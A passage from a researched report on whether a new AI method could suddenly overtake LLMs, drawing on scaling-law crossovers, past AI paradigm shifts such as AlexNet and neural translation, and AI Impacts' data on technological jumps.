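Small changes to the assumptions greatly change where the curves cross. If the challenger's error at 10¹⁸ FLOP were 1.5 times the incumbent's instead of twice, the curves would cross at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, 300 times less compute. If the incumbent's exponent were 0.06 instead of 0.05, they would cross at about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

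### Real crossovers

In machine translation, neural networks trailed an older statistical method when training data was scarce but overtook it as the data grew. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared a neural system with one that used the older method, which translated phrase by phrase. They scored English-to-Spanish translations by how closely they matched human ones. With about 0.4 million words of training text, the neural system scored 1.6 and the older one 16.4. With 24 million words, the neural system led by 25.7 to 24.7, and with all 386 million it led by 31.1 to 28.4.

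Two years later, *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich and Zhang, 2019) showed that much of the early handicap came from using settings meant for large datasets. With those settings, a neural system trained on 100,000 words of German and English scored zero. A smaller vocabulary, smaller training batches and stronger safeguards against memorising raised its score to 16.6, against 15.9 for the older method. The language pair was different, so the two studies are not exactly comparable, but the tuned system beat the older method with less than a hundredth of the text that the neural system had needed in 2017. A small group may therefore be able to lower a challenger's crossover point by tuning the system, without a large training run.

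Most LLMs learn by predicting the next word, while diffusion language models learn by filling in words hidden at random. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares the two when developers have limited text and must train on it repeatedly. Next-word models do better with less compute, but beyond a certain amount the diffusion models overtake them because they keep learning from text they have already seen.

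According to *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), the crossover comes later with more or better text, and earlier with larger models. A method like this could pull ahead without further improvement if LLM developers ran short of new text while their computing budgets kept growing.

### Transformers and LSTMs

The most detailed evidence on advantages that grow with scale comes from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on LSTMs, the networks that the transformer replaced. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, then fitted a scaling law to the best results at each amount of compute.

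The transformer's error fell faster as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.093 against the LSTM's 0.067. The LSTM therefore needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach one error level but 29 times to reach a lower one. At the training budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the estimated gap was about 77-fold.

The team also tested a transformer with several parts reverted to early versions. Its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. Several years of refinement had made transformers somewhat more efficient at every size, but only the switch to a new design had changed the exponent much. If that pattern is general, refining an incumbent will not easily make up for a worse exponent.

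The transformer was probably never worse than the LSTM in any practical test, though. The fitted curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, which an H100 can do in a hundredth of a second. That figure is very rough because it lies far below the range of the experiments, but a useful language model needs vastly more compute. The transformer is therefore a good example of an advantage that grows with scale, but small tests would not have hidden it.

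The team estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM by extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023. Switching to early transformers contributed 352-fold, and correcting the rule for dividing compute between network size and data contributed 3.7-fold, for a combined gain of about 1,300-fold. Because gains multiply, the team compared their logarithms. By that measure, these two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

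These figures come from the current version of the paper. An earlier version put the gaps between LSTMs and transformers at 6.3-fold and 26-fold, and the total gain by 2023 at 6,930-fold. Much of the commentary on the paper uses the earlier numbers.

Even the current total is very uncertain. The networks were small, and the final experiments took three days on eight older chips. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho notes that the original version used LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to estimate gains at 10²³. Over that range, small errors in the exponents change the estimate a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% either way, holding the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold.

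They also warn that few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) describes an updated LSTM that predicts text more accurately than a transformer trained with the same compute. Its way of combining information from different words takes less compute, which leaves more for a larger network. The measured gap is therefore between transformers and the LSTMs of the 2010s, and does not show that the whole LSTM family had reached its limit.

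### How common are growing advantages?

Growing advantages may be more common than Gundlach and colleagues suggest. They assumed that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some parts of the network for each word, give a twofold gain at every scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the AI research organisation Forethought, cites two studies that found larger gains that grow with compute. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The size of such gains is still poorly known, since the higher estimate is for a hundredth of the compute.

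Reasoning training probably depends on scale too, because it works only if the model sometimes solves a problem. Epoch AI suggests that training GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time, although the same idea became very important for much larger models.

But some advantages shrink with scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements work at small scale but fail at large scale. Filtering the training text may be one of them. Patel and Han suggest in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that small networks need carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while large ones can learn from nearly everything. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but was worse than no filtering when there was enough compute.

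It can also be hard to tell whether an advantage is growing. *DAGFormer* (2026) describes a transformer variant with different connections between layers. On the fitted curves, its advantage grows from 1.9-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP to 2.3-fold at 10²¹. If that trend continued, the advantage would reach about sevenfold at 10²⁷. But the exponents of the two curves, 0.30 and 0.27, differ by only about one standard error, so the apparent growth could easily be due to chance.

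### Late discovery

If a method's advantage grows with compute, the later it is discovered, the larger its initial lead. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody discovers the transformer until 2026. By then, the largest training runs use so much compute that a good transformer might be 1,000 times more efficient than an LSTM. A badly built one might be only 100 times more efficient, but that would still be an obvious improvement.

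This weakens the argument that a new paradigm will start behind because its first version is crude. Newer figures from Gundlach and colleagues also weaken it. They put an early style of transformer at 352 times the efficiency of an LSTM at 2023 budgets, even though it still uses the wrong rule for dividing compute. If hasty engineering made it another 20 times less efficient, which is Byrnes's guess for a rushed first attempt, it would still be about 18 times more efficient than the LSTM.

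The longer the discovery takes, the larger the jump. In the invented example, suppose that training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, as they have for notable models, and that neither algorithm changes. The challenger's exponent is twice the incumbent's, so one year of budget growth improves the challenger as much as two years would improve the incumbent. Each year between the crossover and the first large test therefore adds one year to the jump. For transformers and LSTMs, the ratio of the exponents is about 1.4, so a nine-year delay, from 2017 to 2026, would have added about three and a half years to the transformer's lead.

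But that calculation assumes nobody improves the incumbent in the meantime. LSTM researchers would have had nine more years and much larger budgets, and xLSTM suggests they had plenty of improvements left to find.

Refinement could keep the incumbent ahead permanently. In the invented example, a 4.1-fold increase in compute helps the challenger as much as a 17-fold increase (4.1²) would help the incumbent. If engineers also make the incumbent more than 4.1 times as efficient every year, its effective compute grows more than 17-fold a year. A challenger that nobody worked on would then fall further behind, despite its better exponent. Ho's best guess for LLMs, tenfold a year, is above that threshold, but the lower estimates are well below it. Much of the LLMs' gain seems to come from better data, though, which the challenger might also be able to use.

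### Would developers notice soon after the crossover?

The same growth in compute also makes a better method easier to find. Forethought argues that as experiments get larger, a scale-dependent method needs less careful tuning to beat a well-tuned rival, so researchers need less skill to recognise it. They probably could not have overlooked the transformer for long. On this view, researchers notice a challenger soon after budgets pass the crossover point, while its lead is still small. In the invented example, the incumbent would need about four times the challenger's compute to match it one year after the crossover, and 17 times after two years.

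The mistaken rule for dividing compute fits this view. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting it gave almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP and about a sevenfold gain at 10²³. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that developers found the mistake fairly soon after it began to matter much. But they were already training transformers at that scale and only had to divide the compute differently. Someone testing a new paradigm at that scale would first have to build most of the system, without good small-scale results to justify the expense.

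A crossover can therefore go unnoticed for longer if it occurs at a larger scale. Almost any research group can find one at 10¹⁹ FLOP for less than $100. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a single test costs about $400 million, so only the largest companies could find it. But in that case the challenger's lead could not be very large yet. With the exponents from the example, the incumbent would need only five times more compute to match a challenger trained with as much compute as Grok 4.

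A leapfrog is most likely if the crossover is too expensive for most academics to reach but far below the largest budgets. If the crossover is at 10²³ FLOP, one test at that scale costs about $400,000. With Grok 4's compute, the new method would then be so far ahead that the old one would need 5,000 times more compute to match it. A large company could easily pay for that test, so the lead could grow this big only if the companies had not looked into the method or had dismissed it because of its small-scale results.

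### Who could find such a method?

Many useful ideas have not needed large experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations under a cap of eight H100 chips, and about half under a cap on total compute equal to what it took to train GPT-2.

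The inventors of the transformer, which is on the list, used one machine with eight chips, and all the experiments in their paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% of full speed could do that in about three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time.

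A small group could therefore discover the next paradigm. But Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at full scale. The list also contains only ideas that somebody found. It would probably omit a method that loses every test below 10²⁴ FLOP, however good the method was above that, so it cannot show how many such methods researchers have missed.

Among innovations that needed a substantial amount of compute, the total compute per innovation has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median one in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. This may mean that ideas needing little compute are running out, or only that researchers use more chips when they have them.

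### Who would gain from it?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training a network to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone, including those already ahead, can achieve more with the same budget. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to reach new abilities first, while smaller developers catch up to the leaders' earlier abilities.

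Suppose one developer has 10²⁴ FLOP and another has 10²⁷. A new method that is ten times as efficient at every scale has the same effect as increasing their compute to 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ FLOP. The larger developer still has 1,000 times as much effective compute.

At 10²⁴ FLOP the invented challenger only matches the incumbent, so the smaller developer gains nothing by switching. The larger one gets a result that would have taken the incumbent 10³⁰ FLOP, so its advantage in effective compute grows from a thousandfold to a millionfold. A developer with 10²² FLOP would do worse by switching, because the challenger's error at that scale is about 26% higher than the incumbent's. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that past progress in algorithms has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small budgets.

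The people who discover such a method may not benefit most from it. A university group could publish a new design after small experiments, and a large company could be the first to train it at a scale where it beats LLMs. If the company kept its results secret, outsiders might still think the method had failed, even though its first large-scale version was far ahead of LLMs. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers already share less than they used to. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Without publication, ideas spread mainly through employees changing companies or other people making the same discovery.

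The leaders' advantage can shrink if better performance stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better algorithm now helps only those who have not yet reached that level. If LLMs were already close to that point on most everyday tasks, even a millionfold advantage in effective compute would barely improve results on those tasks, and the challenger's lead would appear first on problems that LLMs could not yet solve.

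## What happened when one AI method replaced another?

AI researchers have replaced their leading method several times since 2010. In each of the six cases below, a neural network replaced either software with hand-designed parts or an older kind of network. The scores are historical, and today's systems do much better on all of these tasks.

| Task | Years from first attempts to lead | Challenger's score against incumbent's | Lead in years of earlier progress | Hardware | Builders |
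|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 2011 | About 20 | 18.5% errors against 27.4% with equal data, or 18.6% with more data | Unknown | Graphics cards | Microsoft, with a student from Toronto |
| Image recognition, 2012 | More than 20 | 16.4% errors against 26.2% | 3 to 6 | Two gaming graphics cards | Three people at the University of Toronto |
| Go, 2015 | About 20 | Won 494 of 495 games | A few | One machine with eight graphics cards | DeepMind |
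| Translation, 2016 | 3, or 29 from the first toy version | 24.7 against 22.1 (higher is better) | 2 to 4 | Graphics cards | Three people at the University of Edinburgh |
| Protein structure, 2018 | Unclear, because rivals used neural networks too | 24 of 43 hard cases solved well, against 14 | Unknown | Data-centre chips | DeepMind |
| Image generation, 2021 | 6 | 4.59 against 6.95 (lower is better) | Unknown | Data-centre graphics cards | OpenAI |

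### Image recognition

In the yearly ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture, and it made an error if none was right. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the winners in 2010 and 2011 described each picture with hand-designed features, then passed these to a fairly simple classifier. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a deep neural network named AlexNet won with 16.4%. The runner-up, which used the older approach, got 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

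The older programs had improved by 2.4 points in a year, so AlexNet's gain of 9.4 points equalled nearly four years of progress at that rate. Since one year had passed, AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives the same figure, but notes that errors become harder to remove as they become rarer. Two measures that account for this give jumps of four and six years. All three figures are based on only two years of earlier results.

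Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet and trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards already on sale for computer games. Its basic design, the convolutional network, dated from the 1980s. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes Hinton and two other pioneers as saying that most vision researchers had "largely forsaken" this design before 2012. Nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011.

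This looks like a case of a late first test, which makes a challenger's smooth improvement look like a jump. But the delay was probably much shorter than 20 years. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and needed a very large set of labelled pictures, and the contest that supplied them began only in 2010. There was also a warning in 2011, when a Swiss group won a contest for recognising traffic signs with convolutional networks trained on graphics cards.

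Researchers quickly switched to deep networks. Most of the 24 teams in the 2013 contest used them, and the best error rate fell to 11.7%. A year later it had fallen again, by almost half. The best performance therefore jumped when the new method arrived and then improved faster than it had before.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognition is a better-documented case, because neural networks had already competed there and lost. The established systems used one statistical model to follow the order of sounds and another, a Gaussian mixture, to judge which sound a short stretch of audio contained. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, recall that researchers had some success with neural networks two decades earlier. Those networks had a single layer of units between input and output and were not good enough to challenge the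 established systems. Researchers lacked the computers and training methods for deeper ones. The established systems also improved. Dong Yu of Microsoft told Chang (2011), in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, that a better training method had put them ahead.

By 2009 researchers could train deeper networks. On TIMIT, a small collection of recordings used for trying out ideas, the best network in Hinton and colleagues' comparison got 20.5% of speech sounds wrong, only slightly better than the best older system's 21.7%. In June 2010 George Dahl, a student from Toronto, joined Microsoft as an intern and helped build networks for large vocabularies. Fourteen months later, *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported results on Switchboard, a difficult test made up of phone calls. Training took about 20 days, and the team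 used graphics cards to speed up its experiments.

Hinton and colleagues list the steps between the old kind of network and the new one:

| System | Training speech | Parameters | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 309 hours | 29 million | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 309 hours | 44 million | 29.4% |
| The same, with more of the surrounding audio as input | 309 hours | 45 million | 25.7% |
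| Network with seven hidden layers | 309 hours | 45 million | 19.6% |
| The same, after two refinements | 309 hours | 15 million | 18.5% |
| Incumbent with more data and several passes over each recording | 2,000 hours | 102 million | 18.6% |

In 2011, the simplest network still performed worse than the established method. Adding layers brought the largest improvement, and it did so without adding parameters, so the networks' eventual advantage did not come from size alone.

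The result in the last row is less clear-cut. Microsoft advertised a 33% cut in errors, which is correct for systems with the same training data. But the best older system, which had learned from more than six times as much speech, was only 0.1 points behind. On Switchboard, the new method needed far less training data to reach a similar error rate, but at its debut it barely improved on the best existing result.

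A single test would have given a poor idea of how far deep networks were ahead of older speech recognition systems. On Google's voice-input service, a deep network got 12.3% of words wrong, against 16.0% for Google's best older system, which had learned from much more speech. On television and radio news, the deep network got 17.5% wrong, against 18.8% for the older system. The size of the lead did not depend simply on the amount of training data.

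### Translation

Translation researchers publicly tested neural systems while these still performed worse than the established method. The first neural translator, in 1987, had a vocabulary of 30 to 40 words. The first purely neural system for realistic text appeared in 2013, according to Sennrich's *Neural Machine Translation* (2018).

A year later, a team at Google led by Sutskever trained a large network to translate English into French. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) reports a score of 34.8. That beat a standard phrase-based system, which scored 33.3, but the best system in that year's contest scored 37.0. The new method was still behind the best existing system, even with Google's resources and one of AlexNet's inventors working on it.

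Sennrich (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation*, compares English-to-German translation systems from successive years on the same set of sentences. The later version of the comparison also covers 2017.

| Year | Best older system from Edinburgh | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.3 | None |
| 2014 | 20.9 | None |
| 2015 | 22.0 | 18.9 (Montreal) |
| 2016 | 22.1 | 24.7 (Edinburgh) |
| 2017 | None | 26.0 (Edinburgh) |

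The neural score rose by 5.8 points in a year, though the two systems came from different universities. The older systems would have needed about two more years to reach 24.7 at their 2013–2015 pace, or about four at their slower average pace up to 2016. Anyone following the yearly contest could see neural systems emerging as a rival, but they went from three points behind to nearly three points ahead between one contest and the next.

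Two changes explain much of this. Early neural systems had a fixed vocabulary and failed on rare words, so the Edinburgh team split words into smaller pieces. The team also used German text that had no English version, by having a second system translate it into English and training on the resulting pairs. In a related comparison, adding these pairs raised the neural score from 23.6 to 26.5, while an older system scored 24.4. The older systems had used such text for years, and neural systems had been losing partly because they could not yet use it.

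The researchers who made the switch already knew the older method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) describe the winning systems in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*. Two of the three had built one of the older systems a year before, so they knew exactly what score they had to beat.

The new method's lead also depended on the measure. When people rated translations into English, the Edinburgh system beat a leading online service by 13% on fluency but only 1% on preserving the meaning. From Finnish into English, a phrase-based system still tied for first.

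### Go, proteins and pictures

Neural networks had played Go badly since the 1990s. The best programs of the early 2010s judged a position by playing out thousands of partly random games from it. AlphaGo kept this search and added neural networks that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. In DeepMind's 2016 paper, a version running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest, after giving it four free moves at the start.

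Christiano's estimate of a few years' progress seems reasonable for a lead of that size. But a weaker version had appeared in public, only ten months before AlphaGo beat its first professional. In December 2014, researchers from Toronto and Google published a network that chose moves without any search. It beat an older program in 97% of games and played about as well as a good search program.

In protein structure prediction, DeepMind had its largest lead the second time it entered CASP. In this contest, held every two years, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. When DeepMind first entered in 2018, its program AlphaFold predicted 24 of the 43 hardest cases to a high standard, and the next-best method managed 14. Both methods drew on ideas that academics had developed over the previous decade, including using neural networks to predict which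 parts of a protein touch.

DeepMind then redesigned AlphaFold. In 2020 the new version's typical error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next-best team's was 2.8, although rivals had had two years to learn from the first version. Even an impressive debut may therefore be a poor guide to how far ahead a paradigm will soon be.

Image generation is closer to gradual overtaking. The established method was generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. The new method, diffusion, starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Researchers proposed it in 2015, and by 2020 it was about level with GANs on very small pictures but still well behind on larger ones. The usual score measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from real ones, so lower is better. In early 2021 OpenAI's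 diffusion model scored about 12.3, against 6.95 for a leading GAN from 2018.

Three months later, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI had cut this to 4.59. Most of the gain came from using a separate image classifier to steer each step. Without the classifier, their improved model scored 10.94, which was worse than the GAN. A single discovery like this can produce a lead no matter how often people run tests. The new model was slower than the GAN because it needed many steps to make a picture.

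### Behind for years, then ahead

Several challengers trailed the established method for years, then beat it the first time they were tested with ample resources. In 2010, 20 years of results supported the view that neural networks were a weak approach to speech recognition. Those results came from shallow networks on slow computers, so by 2012 they were almost worthless as a guide to how well the approach could work.

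But it is easy to call a test "well-resourced" only because the challenger won it. Neural speech recognisers lost when they debuted around 1990, and Google's 2014 translation network lost to the best system despite having plenty of resources. Someone who counted these as the debuts, rather than the tests of 2011 and 2016, would conclude that new methods start behind instead of ahead.

The early versions were still useful as additions to older systems. For years, neural networks supplied extra inputs to the older speech recognisers. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a similar period in translation, when networks improved phrase-based systems but could not yet replace them. Sutskever's team used its network to choose among 1,000 candidate translations from a phrase-based system, and the combination came within 0.5 points of the best contest result. This supports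 Greenblatt's expectation that developers will first use a new paradigm together with LLMs.

Few of the winning systems needed large teams. In all six cases, suitable chips existed before the winning system did, but hardware alone was rarely enough. AlexNet also needed ImageNet's labelled pictures, and the Edinburgh team needed a way to use untranslated text.

The leads that can be converted into years range from about two to six years. Leads that long would be much harder to achieve now, because LLMs improve so fast. If the effective compute behind LLMs grows 41-fold a year, the combined rate from earlier, a new method would need a gain of about 70,000-fold to be three years ahead, as AlexNet was.

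There is some support for Christiano's claim that jumps happen where investment is low. The jump was large on ImageNet, where only 21 teams took part in the first three contests combined. Speech recognition was already a commercial product, and on Switchboard the best-resourced older system matched the new method. But Google's voice-input service was also well funded, and the new method led there by a wide margin.

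### The challengers nobody remembers

The table includes only methods that replaced an incumbent, so the fact that all six beat theirs at some point is no evidence about how a typical challenger does. For example, the capsule network, which Hinton proposed in 2017, did well on small images of handwritten digits but isn't in the table because it never displaced convolutional networks. Most failed methods never got a large test.

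The list is useful for the narrower question of how far ahead a winning challenger is when people first notice. It probably overstates that lead, because people remember dramatic victories better than close ones. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) discusses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games with the same method. Some people considered it a sudden jump in the ability to play many games. AI Impacts had not checked this, but argued that one jump among many areas of AI would not make jumps elsewhere much more likely. It also asked whether anybody had been trying hard to improve that ability.

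All six tasks were narrow, too. AlexNet only had to classify images, and it was judged by a single score. A rival to LLMs would have to write, program, use tools and follow instructions, and it could be years ahead at one of these while useless at another. That makes it less likely than the table suggests that a new method would overtake LLMs at everything at once. However, results on a narrow task can fail to show how general a new method is. Within four years of AlexNet, deep networks had also become the leading method in Go and translation, which nobody could have predicted from its ImageNet score.

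### Was reasoning training a new paradigm?

The switch from LSTMs to transformers was broader than any of these, since it affected nearly all work with language. The most recent broad change is reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain of o1 over GPT-4o, its likely starting point. The gain was about ninefold on a test of PhD-level science questions. Across several tests and models, the estimates range from no gain to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about tenfold. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

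If progress is 41-fold a year, a tenfold gain equals about seven months of progress. If only the growth in training budgets counts, it equals about 20 months. Both figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the new training, because for Anthropic's Claude models about half the gain came from letting the model think for longer when it answered, which made its outputs 10 to 20 times longer. Epoch AI also had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. The improvement was large in mathematics, but small or absent in creative writing and in working out where a photograph had been taken. There was essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests.

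Reasoning training counts here as an improvement to LLMs because o1 started from a finished LLM. It never went through a period of being worse than LLMs at almost everything, as a separate paradigm would. There is still a case for calling it a new paradigm, since the models learned from their own successes as well as from human writing, and Epoch AI describes the change as more of a "general paradigm shift" than earlier improvements of similar size.

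If it counts as a new paradigm, it took over with a modest lead and spent no years behind the old one. AlexNet's history was very different, which suggests that how much a new method can take from the old one matters more than whether people call it new.

Progress at the frontier did speed up at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its combined index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. METR's measure of how long a task models can complete began to rise 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, but only loosely. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, five months after the index began to climb faster, so other improvements may have contributed.

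## How often have other technologies arrived far ahead of what they replaced?

The leading method in AI has changed only a few times, so researchers have also looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. The largest such search is by AI Impacts. Its researchers brainstormed candidates, looked for more online and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each candidate, they chose something measurable, such as the height of buildings, and collected past records. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, calling jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. They called a jump robust if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

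In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found that ten events caused large, robust jumps and five more caused moderate ones. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of trend, but the earlier trend was too unclear for this to mean much. The number of trends is 37 in the post's introduction but 38 in its summary. The figures below use 38, which is also the number on the project's main page.

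| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | The same | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
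| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

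### How steady progress made a 351-year jump

Ocean liners had been getting faster for about 80 years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic in 1919. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. That was roughly 80 knots above a record that had been rising by little more than 0.2 knots a year on average.

Planes had become faster gradually. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane had a top speed of 30 miles an hour, about the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing needed about 1,600 miles. Planes became faster for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record, and then all of that progress counted at once. Between 1903 and 1976, the airspeed record had only one jump of more than ten years'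 progress, in 1956.

This was another late first test, but planes could not have attempted it much sooner. A rival to LLMs could be in the same position if it had to master language before it could do most of what people use LLMs for. It might spend years getting better at learning from experience while scoring close to zero on every test of office work.

Grace thinks people could have predicted the missile's jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a very high speed to travel far. It needs about 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic crossing, whereas the fastest record-setting plane on that route in the 1940s flew at 288 knots. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so anyone following rocket development could have worked out that the first rocket able to cross the Atlantic would break the speed record by a huge margin.

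### What else did the large jumps have in common?

Many of these jumps were on measures that few people were trying to improve. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The long-range Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, so Germany may have built it mainly to frighten Parisians.

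AI Impacts compared trends in a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, with all the other trends it studied. The 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less robust jumps, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. None of the six trends in a product's overall performance had a large jump. Six is a small sample, but this fits Christiano's view that progress is smooth on the measures people care about most.

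Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors both depended on new science. A 1957 theory seemed to rule out superconductors that worked above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic superconductor that worked at around that limit, 26 years ahead of the trend. A year later a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin. The first ceramic was moderately ahead and the second was far ahead, much as AlphaFold's second version had a larger lead than its first.

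The superconductor record rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. This combination of a jump and faster growth seems to be common. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a challenger that starts ahead will probably pull further ahead.

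Some famous inventions produced no measurable jump. Penicillin was hardly more effective against syphilis than the previous drug, provided patients took the full treatment, though it was far less unpleasant. Optical fibre was a completely different technology from copper, but when it replaced copper in transatlantic cables after 1980, it started at about the same level, and the cables' total capacity kept growing smoothly.

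### How common are jumps?

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of the 38 trends, but it had looked for trends that seemed likely to have one. It therefore treats the figure as a loose upper limit. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 trends contain a large jump. If researchers study the 60 that seem most likely to contain one and find a jump in 20, they will get a rate of 33% when the true rate is 5%.

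One forecaster tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, the forecaster judged that 19 had plausibly had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 technologies, or 24%, had jumps that looked big. If only a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter test, the rate would be 8%.

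This sample is fairer, but the judgments were quick and subjective. The list also mixed broad fields such as robotics with narrow ones such as condoms, and a broad field has more chances to contain a jump. Readers disputed several cases, including the MOSFET, the type of transistor in modern chips. It was slower and less reliable than existing transistors when it first appeared. It transformed the industry, but computing power per dollar grew at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

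Both studies also count jumps at any point in a technology's history. In the forecaster's sample, the first big jump came an average of 88 years after the technology began (counting from 1750 for older technologies), so many of these jumps must have happened within an established technology rather than at the debut of a new one. AI Impacts' trends had large, robust jumps at a rate of about 0.1% a year, or about a 1% chance in any given decade. That is probably too low for a decade in which one technology replaces another, because replacements caused several of the biggest jumps. A better estimate would need a list of replacements, including those that caused no big jump, and neither study includes one.

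### A century of progress may be a small improvement

Most of these trends advanced very little in a year, so quadrupling the speed of an Atlantic crossing equaled 351 years of progress. If the effective compute behind LLMs grows 41-fold a year, a fourfold gain would equal less than five months of progress.

The best explosives before nuclear weapons were about twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. LLMs would take about two years to make a gain that large, more than 2,000-fold, in effective compute. The comparison is loose, because a thousandfold gain in effective compute does not make an AI a thousand times as useful. But at this rate, a challenger would need a gain of about 10¹⁶-fold to be ten years ahead of LLMs. AI Impacts did not count jumps of less than ten years, so its totals are a poor guide to how often a newcomer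 leads by the two or three years that would matter in AI.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the growth of British warships had been accelerating, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that includes this acceleration. AI progress has accelerated too, so two people using different curves could disagree about whether a new paradigm leapfrogged the old one.

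### Do new technologies usually start out worse?

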